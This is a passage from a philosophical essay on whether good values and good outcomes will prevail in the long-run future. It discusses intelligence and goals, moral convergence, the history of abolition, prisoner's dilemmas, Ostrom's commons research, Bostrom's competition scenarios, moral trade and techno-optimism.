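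Land holds that nature has never produced a final goal except by exaggerating an instrumental one. Almost any goal gives an agent reason to survive, gather resources and become more intelligent. He thinks these are the only goals that matter in the end, and that intelligence matters most, because minds devoted to improving themselves will outcompete all others.

Some arithmetic supports Land. Suppose two agents start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything and grows by 5% a year, while the other spends a little on something it loves and grows by 4.95%. After 10,000 years, the first will be more than 100 times as rich as the second. But the second agent could postpone its spending until it had no serious rivals, so competition would never remove its goal. Gandhi can also reasonably refuse Land's pill. A mother might turn down any amount of intelligence if it came with a serious risk that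 she would stop loving her children, and she can use the intelligence she already has to weigh that risk.

Even if Land is right, his view gives us little reason to expect good outcomes. He accepts that minds devoted to their own growth might have no use for humanity. Their success would count as a good outcome only if we defined "good" as whatever the most capable agents want.

Jessica Taylor, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in California, proposes the obliqueness thesis, which holds that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's goals without bringing all agents to the same ones. She doubts both that goals vary independently of intelligence and that they converge to a single point as intelligence grows.

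One of her reasons is that simple minds rarely have consistent preferences. Someone might prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. If they started with juice, they might pay a penny to swap it for coffee, another to swap the coffee for tea, and a third to swap the tea for juice. They would then have juice again and be three pence poorer. A more intelligent agent would tend to notice this and revise its preferences. But consistency doesn't determine what an agent wants, since a consistent agent can rank the drinks in any order.

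Learning can also invalidate the concepts a person uses to define their goals. If someone's deepest aim is to please a river god and they discover that no such god exists, their aim has to change. They might decide to protect the river, worship something else or give up worship, and the discovery doesn't determine which. Taylor thinks that human values face many problems of this kind, because people formed those values long before anyone knew much physics.

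Taylor is probably right that intelligence and goals are entangled, but a change of goals need not be an improvement. A slaveholder who believes that all men are created equal can become consistent by freeing his slaves or by giving up the belief. John C. Calhoun, an American senator and a leading defender of slavery, publicly attacked the belief in 1848.

### Why present agreement may not last

People with very different worldviews already agree on a great deal. Nearly everyone values health, wealth and some freedom to run their own lives, and many moral disputes turn out to be about facts. Two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences. This agreement can give the impression that humanity has nearly converged.

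In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argue that this agreement is a poor guide to the future. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people with quite different ultimate goals can agree about them now. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that only satisfied preferences matter will both want to cure malaria. If they could redesign human life, the first might aim for unbroken bliss with hardly any preferences, which the second might regard as a disaster.

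Some agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church practised polygamy until 1890, when its president, facing harsh measures from the US government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. People who conform in public often come to believe what they profess, or their children do. Because power can produce agreement in this way, the agreement doesn't show that the more powerful side was right.

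MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people have done very little moral reflection so far, so their views may move much further apart as they do more. Similarly, two walkers who set out from the same place will still be close together after 10 metres, but they may be far apart after 100 miles. In a note to *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill's collection of these essays, they suggest modelling reflection as a random walk, in which the average distance between two people's views grows with the square root of time. A hundred times as much reflection would then leave their views ten times as far apart, on average.

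The model assumes that nothing pulls people towards the truth, which a moral realist would deny. Suppose each person's view moves one step left or right at random, 10,000 times. It will typically end up about 100 steps from where it began. If each move also closes 1% of the remaining distance to the truth, the view will typically settle at about 7 steps from the truth. So even a weak pull makes a great difference in the long run, although 7 steps might still be too far if only a very exact moral view is good enough.

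MacAskill and Moorhouse think people would need a very exact view of what is good to reach a "mostly great" future, one at least half as good as the best humanity could achieve if things went exceptionally well. They think few possible futures are that good. A world without poverty, disease or war might fall far short if its people neglected some other important good.

Their main argument is a dilemma. If moral realism is true, people may converge on correct moral beliefs, but there is no reason to expect those beliefs to suit us, and most people might find them alien. If moral beliefs don't necessarily motivate action, people could accept the truth and ignore it, just as many people think they should give more to charity but don't. If moral beliefs do motivate action, people might avoid learning the truth, just as others change the subject when charity comes up.

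If moral realism is false, morality will be less alien, because it will depend on what people care about. But then nothing makes different people converge on the same values. On the simplest antirealist view, an outcome is better from your point of view if you prefer it. People's preferences differ, so society can't converge on all of them. A more sophisticated view appeals to what you would prefer after ideal reflection. Somebody then has to decide what counts as ideal, for instance how much weight to give to intuitions or how far to depart from one's original values. A single correct way to decide this would be the kind of objective standard that antirealists reject.

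Even two people who became convinced utilitarians would still have to agree about which experiences are best, what kinds of mind can have them and how to compare them with pain. If there were 20 such questions, and the two had a 90% chance of agreeing on each one independently of the others, they would have only about a 12% chance of agreeing on all of them.

This dilemma is a strong objection to the idea that a nearly perfect future is guaranteed, but a much weaker objection to more modest hopes. Most people would call a world without poverty, disease or war a very good outcome, and they can pursue it together while disagreeing about ultimate values. The half of the dilemma directed at moral realists is also weaker than the other half. Realists could say that the truth about suffering is not alien to us, since anyone who has been in severe pain knows why it is bad. That would explain how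 someone could learn a moral fact and be moved by it at once, though it explains concern for one's own pain more easily than concern for other people's.

### What wealth, patience and advice could do

MacAskill and Moorhouse take several reasons for optimism seriously, including the possibility that people may become enormously rich. Spending more on oneself usually brings less and less benefit, whereas the thousandth life saved matters as much as the first. Someone who would rather help others than spend more than $1 million a year on themselves would give away nothing from an income of $1 million, but 99.9% of an income of $1 billion. In a rich enough society, most of the world's resources could therefore go toward doing good even if people only weakly want to do good.

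Today's billionaires don't behave much like this. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that. This figure somewhat understates their generosity because they save most of their income, and giving may be 20% to 50% of what they spend. But some selfish desires have no limit. A person might want to live twice as long however long they have already lived, or to own more galaxies than a rival does.

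Patience might favour good aims too. People who care about future generations have more reason to save, so their wealth will grow faster than that of people who spend everything now. Over centuries they could come to own most of the world. But a patient fanatic would benefit as much as a patient philanthropist. The process is also slow, and somebody may lock in the important decisions before it has much effect.

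Advanced AI could give everyone better advice by correcting factual errors, pointing out contradictions and thinking of moral arguments that no human would have found. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to remove much disagreement. But people may not ask for advice about what to want. Politicians generally choose advisers who share their outlook and can help them carry it out. People may also keep their current aims even if they suspect that reflection would change them. For example, you might suspect that after a million years of reflection you would no longer see any reason to put your partner's interests above a stranger's, but you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present.

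These considerations have changed MacAskill's mind somewhat. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised this to nearly 10% after hearing some of the arguments for optimism, then lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%, after studying them more closely. Much of the remaining hope depends on trade between people with different values, not on everyone coming to share the same ones.

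The estimate is an average across possible futures, not the probability of a good one. A future could be far better than the present and still have only 1% of the value MacAskill thinks is achievable. The figures are also personal judgments about things nobody has data on, so the direction they moved is more informative than their exact size.

### Slavery and the surveys

History provides some data on whether people's aims improve. According to *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, Smith argued that moral debate has tended to produce agreement in the past, and that this is evidence it will continue to do so.

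His best example is slavery. It existed in many societies for thousands of years, and early critics such as Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop, did not start a lasting movement against it. Vermont banned adult slavery in 1777. By 1888, when Brazil freed its last slaves, the practice was illegal throughout the Americas, and today no government openly defends it.

Historians disagree about whether abolition was likely. Christopher Leslie Brown argued in *Moral Capital* (2006) that the organised British campaign against slavery grew out of the American Revolution. Each side accused the other of hypocrisy about liberty, and opposing slavery became a way to gain moral prestige. Without that quarrel, the campaign might have come much later or not at all. MacAskill's 2022 book drew on this work to argue that abolition was not inevitable.

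Others have thought that economic change would have ended slavery anyway. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain abolished slavery as the Caribbean plantations declined. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the plantations were thriving when Britain banned the slave trade in 1807. Abolition also cost the British government £20 million in compensation to slave owners in the 1830s, about 40% of its annual spending. On the whole, the evidence suggests that moral conviction mattered a good deal. This supports the idea of moral learning, but it also implies that abolition depended on whether the people with that conviction won.

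The number of countries that abolished slavery makes the case for convergence look stronger than it is, because many did so under British pressure. Abolition also came about more independently, as in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, where enslaved people began a revolt in 1791 that ended slavery and created Haiti. Luck affected when abolition happened, but as with the start of modern economic growth, that doesn't show it would never have happened otherwise. A society can also give up a moral gain within a few years. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794 but restored it in 1802, and Nazi Germany forced millions of foreigners to work in conditions close to slavery.

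The World Values Survey, which has questioned people in many countries since 1981, offers broader evidence. As societies industrialize and then move to a knowledge economy, people tend to put less weight on religion and traditional authority, worry less about survival, and care more about expressing themselves. Most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies, which would have seemed strange two centuries ago.

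Countries' values may nonetheless be diverging. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed the survey and found a growing gap over 40 years between Western countries and the rest of the world. MacAskill cites their study with some caution. People in Europe, the Americas and Oceania became more accepting of divorce and homosexuality, for example, while attitudes in Africa and Asia stayed the same or became slightly less accepting. The result depends partly on which values the researchers chose to measure, but it is evidence against any simple account in which all countries' values converge.

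### Judging the past by its own products

Even if all values were converging, we would need a reason to think they were converging on the right ones. We got our values from the same history that we are using them to judge, so we should expect that history to seem to have been moving toward them. MacAskill illustrates this with a passage by the American writer Douglas Hofstadter about a sunset over the sea, in which each person on the beach sees a line of light on the water pointing straight at them.

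MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest other explanations for the liberal trend. The trend may be a single wave that could have gone differently, for instance if China had industrialized first or Germany had won the Second World War. Liberal societies may have prospered because their values suited an industrial economy, in which case the trend could end when the economy changes. Countries may also have grown more alike because similar values make trade easier and war less likely. None of these explanations would give much reason to expect further improvement.

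People also tend to notice the changes they approve of. Someone who thinks it is good to create more happy lives could regard the move to smaller families as an enormous loss. If American women had kept having at least four children on average, the United States would now have more than a billion people. Few readers will share this view, but those who do can tell a story of moral decline as consistent as the usual story of progress.

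The philosopher Michael Huemer has given perhaps the best argument that moral progress is real. In a 2016 paper, he pointed out that over the past few centuries, attitudes in many countries have become more liberal on many apparently separate issues, including slavery, torture, war, democracy and the treatment of women. These changes fit together because they all involve recognising people as equals and rejecting needless violence and coercion. Huemer thinks unrelated causes would be unlikely to produce such a coherent pattern. He thinks a better explanation is that people have gradually discovered moral truths, led by reformers who were a little better than others at seeing past the prejudices of their time.

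A single cause other than truth could also produce a coherent pattern. For example, rising wealth might make people more tolerant about everything at once. Huemer's explanation is more persuasive where we can see what people learned. Defenders of slavery made false factual claims, such as the Louisiana doctor Samuel Cartwright's theory, published in 1851, that slaves ran away because of a mental illness. Former slaves such as Frederick Douglass refuted such claims by describing what slavery was like. Anyone can recognize this as learning, whatever their values, and it changed what many people wanted.

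The philosopher Hanno Sauer argues in *Moral Teleology* (2023) that moral history can have a direction without any cosmic purpose behind it. On his account, certain social mechanisms, combined with the right institutions, consistently push societies towards moral improvement. This is more plausible than Condorcet's unbreakable chain because it allows progress to stop or reverse when the institutions fail. It also means that moral progress depends on maintaining those institutions, which the growth of knowledge alone doesn't ensure.

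One of these mechanisms is surely that victims can complain. Slaves rebelled, workers went on strike and women marched for the vote, and each group forced others to notice harms they had ignored. Animals can't do this. Factory farms did not exist in 1900, but by 2025 they were killing more than 70 billion land animals a year. If chickens can suffer, as the evidence suggests, this may be one of the largest moral failures in history, and it grew while people were becoming richer, better educated and better informed about animals' minds.

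MacAskill and Moorhouse expect more problems of this kind. People may one day design digital minds that can suffer but never protest, or that sincerely enjoy their servitude. People who never come to exist can't complain either, so nobody will correct us if we are wrong about how many lives it is good to create.

Concern for others can still spread without pressure from the victims. The European Union banned the most cramped cages for laying hens from 2012, after campaigns by people who had nothing to gain from the ban. A defender of moral learning can reasonably say that factory farming is only a century old, while slavery lasted far longer. But most people who have heard the campaigners' arguments still eat chicken, even though those arguments have been widely available for decades.

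## Whether well-informed agents with good aims produce good outcomes together

Even if people know all the relevant facts and want good things, choices that make sense for each of them can combine into a result that nobody wants.

### A dilemma with nothing hidden

Imagine two neighbouring countries that can each let doctors prescribe antibiotics either freely or only when a patient clearly needs them. Free use saves 300 people a year in the country that allows it, because doctors sometimes fail to recognise a serious infection. But free use in either country also breeds resistant bacteria, which cross the border and kill 200 people a year in each country. Both governments know these figures, and each wants to save as many of its own citizens as it can. The table shows how many lives each country gains or loses a year, compared with when both restrict antibiotics.

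| | Neighbour restricts | Neighbour allows free use |
|---|---|---|
| Country restricts | 0 | −200 |
| Country allows free use | +100 | −100 |

Each government saves 100 more of its own citizens by allowing free use, whatever its neighbour does. So both allow it, and 100 more people die each year in each country than if both had restricted it.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a type of problem that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that the reasoning requires only that each player knows their own payoffs. It still holds if everybody knows everything about everybody else, so further knowledge does not help. The players don't have to be selfish either, since people who rationally pursue any goals separately may all achieve less than they could have together.

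If the two governments counted foreign lives as much as domestic ones, both would restrict use, because free use in one country would save 300 people and kill 400. But impartial people may still disagree about what is good, and then a dilemma can arise between supporters of different causes rather than between countries.

Even people with identical aims have to coordinate. Drivers who all want to avoid crashes will keep to the left if everyone else does, even if they would all be better off on the right. When Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967, the government stopped most traffic and moved everyone over on the same night.

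### Repetition and enforcement

The two governments can do better if they face the same choice every year. Suppose each restricts antibiotics until the other stops, and then permanently allows free use. A government that cheats gains 100 lives in the first year and loses 100 in every later year that the two countries still affect each other. If there is a 90% chance each year that they will still affect each other the next year, it can expect nine such years and a loss of 900 lives. Restraint is worthwhile whenever the chance is at least 50%.

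Lasting distrust is also stable, because if each government expects the other to allow free use forever, neither gains by restricting use alone. Repeated interaction therefore makes a good result possible but not certain.

Mistakes can also end restraint. If there is a 2% chance each year that one government wrongly believes the other has cheated, and neither ever forgives, restraint lasts 50 years on average and eventually ends with probability one. If both governments instead return to restraint after five years of free use, they restrain themselves about 91% of the time but keep relapsing, as the society did in the model of good and bad centuries.

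Knowing too much about one another can even prevent cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a game in which two people take turns removing one or two dollar bills from a stack. The game ends when someone takes two. With 100 bills, they could each leave with $50. But whoever faces the last two bills will take both. The player before them, foreseeing this, will take two first, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier turn. If both players are perfectly rational and certain of each other's rationality, the first player takes $2 and the game ends with $98 left in the stack. Real people rarely play like this. A slight doubt about whether the other player is strictly rational can make it sensible to cooperate for a long time.

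An enforceable agreement works more directly. Suppose the two countries share a vaccine programme that saves 150 people a year in each, and a country loses its share if it allows free use of antibiotics. A country would then lose 50 more lives by allowing free use than by restricting it, whatever its neighbour does. But somebody has to check how doctors prescribe and withhold vaccines from a country that breaks the agreement, and each country might prefer to leave that unpleasant work to the other.

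### What Ostrom found on the commons

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share a pasture will ruin it, because each herder gets the whole benefit of an extra cow but bears only part of the damage. Many readers concluded that only governments or private owners could protect such resources. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent decades testing that conclusion.

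In laboratory experiments with Roy Gardner and James Walker, she gave eight people tokens to invest. A token earned 5 points in a safe investment. In a shared resource it earned

23 − T/4 points,

where T was the total the group had put into that resource. The group does best when T is 36. Each token in the resource then earns 14 points, and the group makes 9 × 36, or 324 points, more than it would have made from the safe investment. But at that total, any one person still gains by adding another token. Game theory predicts that they will go on adding tokens until T reaches 64, where the group's extra profit is only 2 × 64, or 128 points.

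At first, people who could not communicate earned even less than predicted. When people could meet and talk between rounds, they earned much more, although nothing bound them to their promises. When the experimenters let them fine each other but not talk, they spent so much on fines that their net earnings fell. Groups that could talk and chose to set up their own system of fines did best, earning about 90% of the maximum even after paying for the fines.

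Villagers in Colombia who played a similar game about cutting trees also did better by talking than under an outside rule with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection. In the field, Ostrom's colleague Edella Schlager found that 33 of 44 groups of coastal fishers had worked out rules about who could fish and how. In Nepal, where the researchers eventually recorded 229 irrigation systems, those that farmers ran generally produced more rice and shared water more fairly than those the government ran.

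Ostrom found no particular rule that worked everywhere, but long-lived arrangements for sharing a resource had features in common. It was clear who could use the resource, the users had a say in the rules, the monitors answered to the users, and penalties started small and grew with repeated offences. About two thirds of roughly 100 later studies supported her list of features.

This is strong evidence that people who share a resource can avoid ruining it, but weaker evidence about how often they do. Ostrom's team screened more than 500 case studies to find about 90 with enough information, and scholars may have been more likely to write about arrangements that lasted. Ostrom stressed that many groups fail. The features on her list are also much harder to reproduce for the atmosphere, because its billions of users cannot all meet and some are not yet born.

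### Power to repair and power to break

As people become more capable, a shared resource that was once safe can become fragile. For centuries, fishers off Newfoundland caught cod with simple gear and rarely took more than 300,000 tonnes a year. Then factory trawlers arrived with sonar and enormous nets, and the catch passed 800,000 tonnes in 1968. The stock collapsed, and Canada closed the commercial fishery from 1992 until 2024. The earlier fishers may have been no wiser than the trawler captains, but they lacked the means to destroy the stock.

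Greater ability also helps people repair damage. Chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 as safe refrigerants, and other chemists worked out in 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer. In 1987 governments agreed to phase them down. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join, and eventually every country did. Scientists expect the ozone hole over Antarctica to close in the 2060s. This success depended on affordable substitutes and on having only a few large manufacturers. Agreements to cut carbon dioxide have made much slower progress, because nearly everyone produces it.

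More power does not by itself change anyone's incentives. If every number in the antibiotics example were ten times as large, each government would still prefer free use, and each country would lose 1,000 people a year instead of 100. The gain from a working agreement would also be ten times as large. Growing agency therefore makes cooperation more important, but whether people cooperate depends on their institutions.

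### Competition that rewards the joyless

Cooperation might also fail too gradually for anyone to call it a disaster. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom criticised the assumption that evolution will keep producing valuable things because it produced us. He imagined a future in which people can upload their minds to computers, copy themselves and alter the copies. Competition might then favour beings that had lost much of what makes life worth living.

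He described two ways this could happen. People might hand over more and more of their thinking to efficient specialised programs, until what remained was highly capable but no longer conscious. Or minds might stay conscious but give up humour, love, music and play, because those who spent all their time working would earn more and make more copies of themselves.

A small difference in copying rates can be enough for beings that do nothing but work to outnumber everyone else. Suppose they start as one being in 1,000 and make ten copies for every nine that the others make. They outnumber the others after 66 rounds of copying, and by 1,000 to 1 after about 132. This can happen without anyone being persuaded or attacked, so those who love music can become a tiny minority even if they all keep loving it.

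Joyless minds might not outcompete others, since many intelligent animals play, probably because play teaches them something, and friendship helps people work together. Bostrom replies that an activity may be useful in one environment and a waste of time in another. People also sing and joke partly to show off qualities that are hard to fake, and minds that could inspect each other directly would not need such displays. Like the patient agent in the reply to Land, lovers of music could work as hard as their rivals for now and enjoy themselves later, but only if the competition ends.

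Bostrom's remedy is to control the competition, for example by taxing the joyless and subsidising everyone else. That would require what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making body at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, or even a self-sustaining moral code that everyone shared. Bostrom (2006) says in *What is a singleton?* that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and that a good one would solve coordination problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve.

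The remedy has serious dangers, because a singleton could lock in bad values, like the world government that Hanson worried about. Its control would have to begin before the workers became too powerful to tax, when the threat might still seem far-fetched. It would also have to reach everywhere, because a few workers who escaped could multiply undetected. Whether a singleton is worth these risks depends on how likely Bostrom's scenario is, and nobody has good evidence about that.

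### Larger circles of cooperation

The American journalist Robert Wright draws a more hopeful lesson from history in *Nonzero* (2000). He argues that people keep finding ways to interact that benefit both sides, and that inventions such as writing, money and printing help them do this with more people over longer distances. Humans once lived in bands of a few dozen, and today two countries have more than a billion citizens each.

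*The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), by John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, describes a similar pattern in biology over a much longer period. Separate genes joined into chromosomes, simple cells combined into complex ones, single cells formed animals and plants, and some insects formed colonies. At each step, things that had reproduced separately came to reproduce as parts of a larger whole. Such wholes often have ways of suppressing cheats. In a honeybee colony, for example, workers eat most of the eggs that other workers lay.

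The evolutionary record suggests that cooperation has an advantage, because a group that works together can often outcompete one that doesn't. But some forms of cooperation seem to evolve much more easily than others. Multicellular life evolved at least two dozen times, whereas complex cells seem to have arisen only once in nearly four billion years. If complex cells were that unlikely to arise, the history of life on Earth may have depended a good deal on luck.

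A larger circle of cooperation also does not necessarily benefit everyone inside it. Skin cells die in enormous numbers to protect the body, and Rome kept order over a vast area while millions of its people were slaves. Wright accepts that war did much to enlarge societies, since people cooperate more closely when they have a common enemy. Worldwide cooperation would remove that pressure, and it would leave no rival societies to take over after a failure, as they have in the past.

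### Trading across moral differences

People can also cooperate by bargaining, which does not require them to agree about what is good. In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who hates litter. If Bob starts recycling in return for Annie not dropping litter, both think the world has improved.

The gains can be very large when people want different resources. Suppose two groups, the settlers and the expanders, divide 100 star systems, ten of them nearby. The settlers care only about the nearby systems, while the expanders value all 100 equally. If they split both the nearby and the distant systems evenly, each group gets half of what it wants. If the settlers then swap their 45 distant systems for the expanders' five nearby ones, the settlers have everything they want and the expanders have 90% of what they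 want.

The groups can't make such a swap if both value every system equally and want to use them for incompatible purposes, so each stays at 50%. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that similar views can be the hardest to reconcile. Two people who think worship matters most, but worship different gods, may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Sometimes one use of a resource can satisfy both sides. People who value bliss and people who value wisdom might build a society whose members have both. But if each side wants something very specific, a compromise may be worth little to either.

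Wealth could make such bargains harder. Once people have a home and security, most of their remaining desires may have no limit, and then everyone competes for the same things. The result of a bargain can therefore depend on when people make it.

Threats could do more damage. A group might threaten to do something that another group considers terrible unless it gets its way. Decent people may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody ever carried one out. Carrying out even a few might ruin a good future. For example, if 98 of every 100 units of resources each produce one unit of good, and the other two go into carrying out threats and each do 50 units of harm, the harm slightly exceeds the good. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that they have not studied threats in depth and are not sure that all sides would accept a legal system that prevented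 threats.

Trade also requires that people with many different views have something to bargain with. If one person in 1,000 holds the best moral view, and ten people chosen at random control everything, the chance that any of them holds it is only about 1%. Majority rule would spread power more widely, but a majority could still ban something it mildly dislikes even if a minority values it enormously.

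Some good results need neither good aims nor moral bargains. Trade for private gain has done much to make the world rich, though few people have ever aimed at that. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that self-interest would be enough for the best futures, because a deal that benefits the people making it may harm others or leave them out. They give the example of digital servants created for their owners' convenience. Markets work best for people who can pay and can refuse a deal, and everyone else needs other institutions to protect them.

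### Optimism and effort

If so much depends on institutions, it matters whether optimists help build them. In *Techno-Optimism*, Danaher defines techno-optimism as the view that technology plays a key part in making good prevail over bad. He says an argument for it needs four premises: a claim about present or future facts, a set of values to judge them by, a judgment that good does or will prevail by those values, and a claim that technology is an important reason why. The strongest version holds that good is certain to prevail by a wide margin and that technology is necessary and sufficient for this.

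One of the five criticisms Danaher considers is that optimists measure progress by the wrong values. They can reply that many measures have improved at once, including health, education and wealth, so most critics will find something they care about. Another criticism is that people get used to what they have and soon want more. This limits gains in happiness, but a child who survives an illness is better off even if everyone has come to expect children to survive.

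A third criticism is that progress will exhaust the resources it depends on. Optimists often point out that an aluminium drinks can weighed 85 grams in the 1950s and less than 13 by 2011. Critics answer that total consumption of a material can still rise when each item uses less of it. In the very long run, physics also seems to imply that the universe will run out of usable energy. Danaher suggests that some unknown technology might avoid the problem, but he admits that the idea is highly speculative. The possibility of such a technology does not support the claim that good outcomes are inevitable.

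Danaher largely accepts the criticism that technology is not enough. A society also needs ways to produce ideas, select the beneficial ones and put them into practice. Markets select profitable ideas and democracies select popular ones, but neither reliably selects beneficial ones.

The criticism he takes most seriously is that optimism about the future is irrational because nobody can predict technology far ahead. He replies that pessimists cannot predict it either, and then defends a modest optimism based on human agency. On this view, it is at least possible that good will prevail with technology's help, and whether it does depends partly on what people do together. Believing they can succeed makes people more likely to act, so they should cultivate that belief and act on it.

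As evidence, Danaher cites studies in which patients with HIV or breast cancer who believed they could influence their health tended to do better. These studies give limited support to his conclusion. Patients who were less ill may have found it easier to be hopeful. Also, a patient who takes her medicine gets the benefit herself, whereas someone who works for a better world shares the benefit with billions of people who may do nothing.

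The effect of optimism on a shared project depends on what people believe. Suppose a town needs 600 of its 1,000 residents to build a flood wall. Residents who doubt that enough others will come may stay at home to avoid wasting their effort, and Danaher's kind of optimism could bring them out. But residents who are sure that the wall will go up without their help also have a reason to stay at home. If everyone is sure of this, nobody comes and the town floods.

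The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti, whose work Danaher builds on, likewise warns against believing that everything will be fine and we can sit back. The psychologists Gabriele Oettingen and Doris Mayer reported in 2002 that graduates who expected to find a job went on to receive more offers, while those who often daydreamed about success sent fewer applications and received fewer offers. Walter Benjamin made a similar point about politics in 1940, blaming the German workers' movement for believing that it was swimming with the current of history.

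Belief that an outcome is inevitable can make people passive, but it can also make them work harder. Max Weber argued that Calvinists, who thought God had already decided whom to save, worked harder to find signs that they were among the chosen. Many Marxists who regarded revolution as inevitable devoted their lives to bringing it about. There seems to be no good evidence on which effect is more common among people who believe in progress.

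A defender of inevitability could say that good will prevail because people will certainly keep working for it. This is consistent, but it makes the inevitability claim a forecast of how people will behave, including how they will respond to hearing that success is certain.
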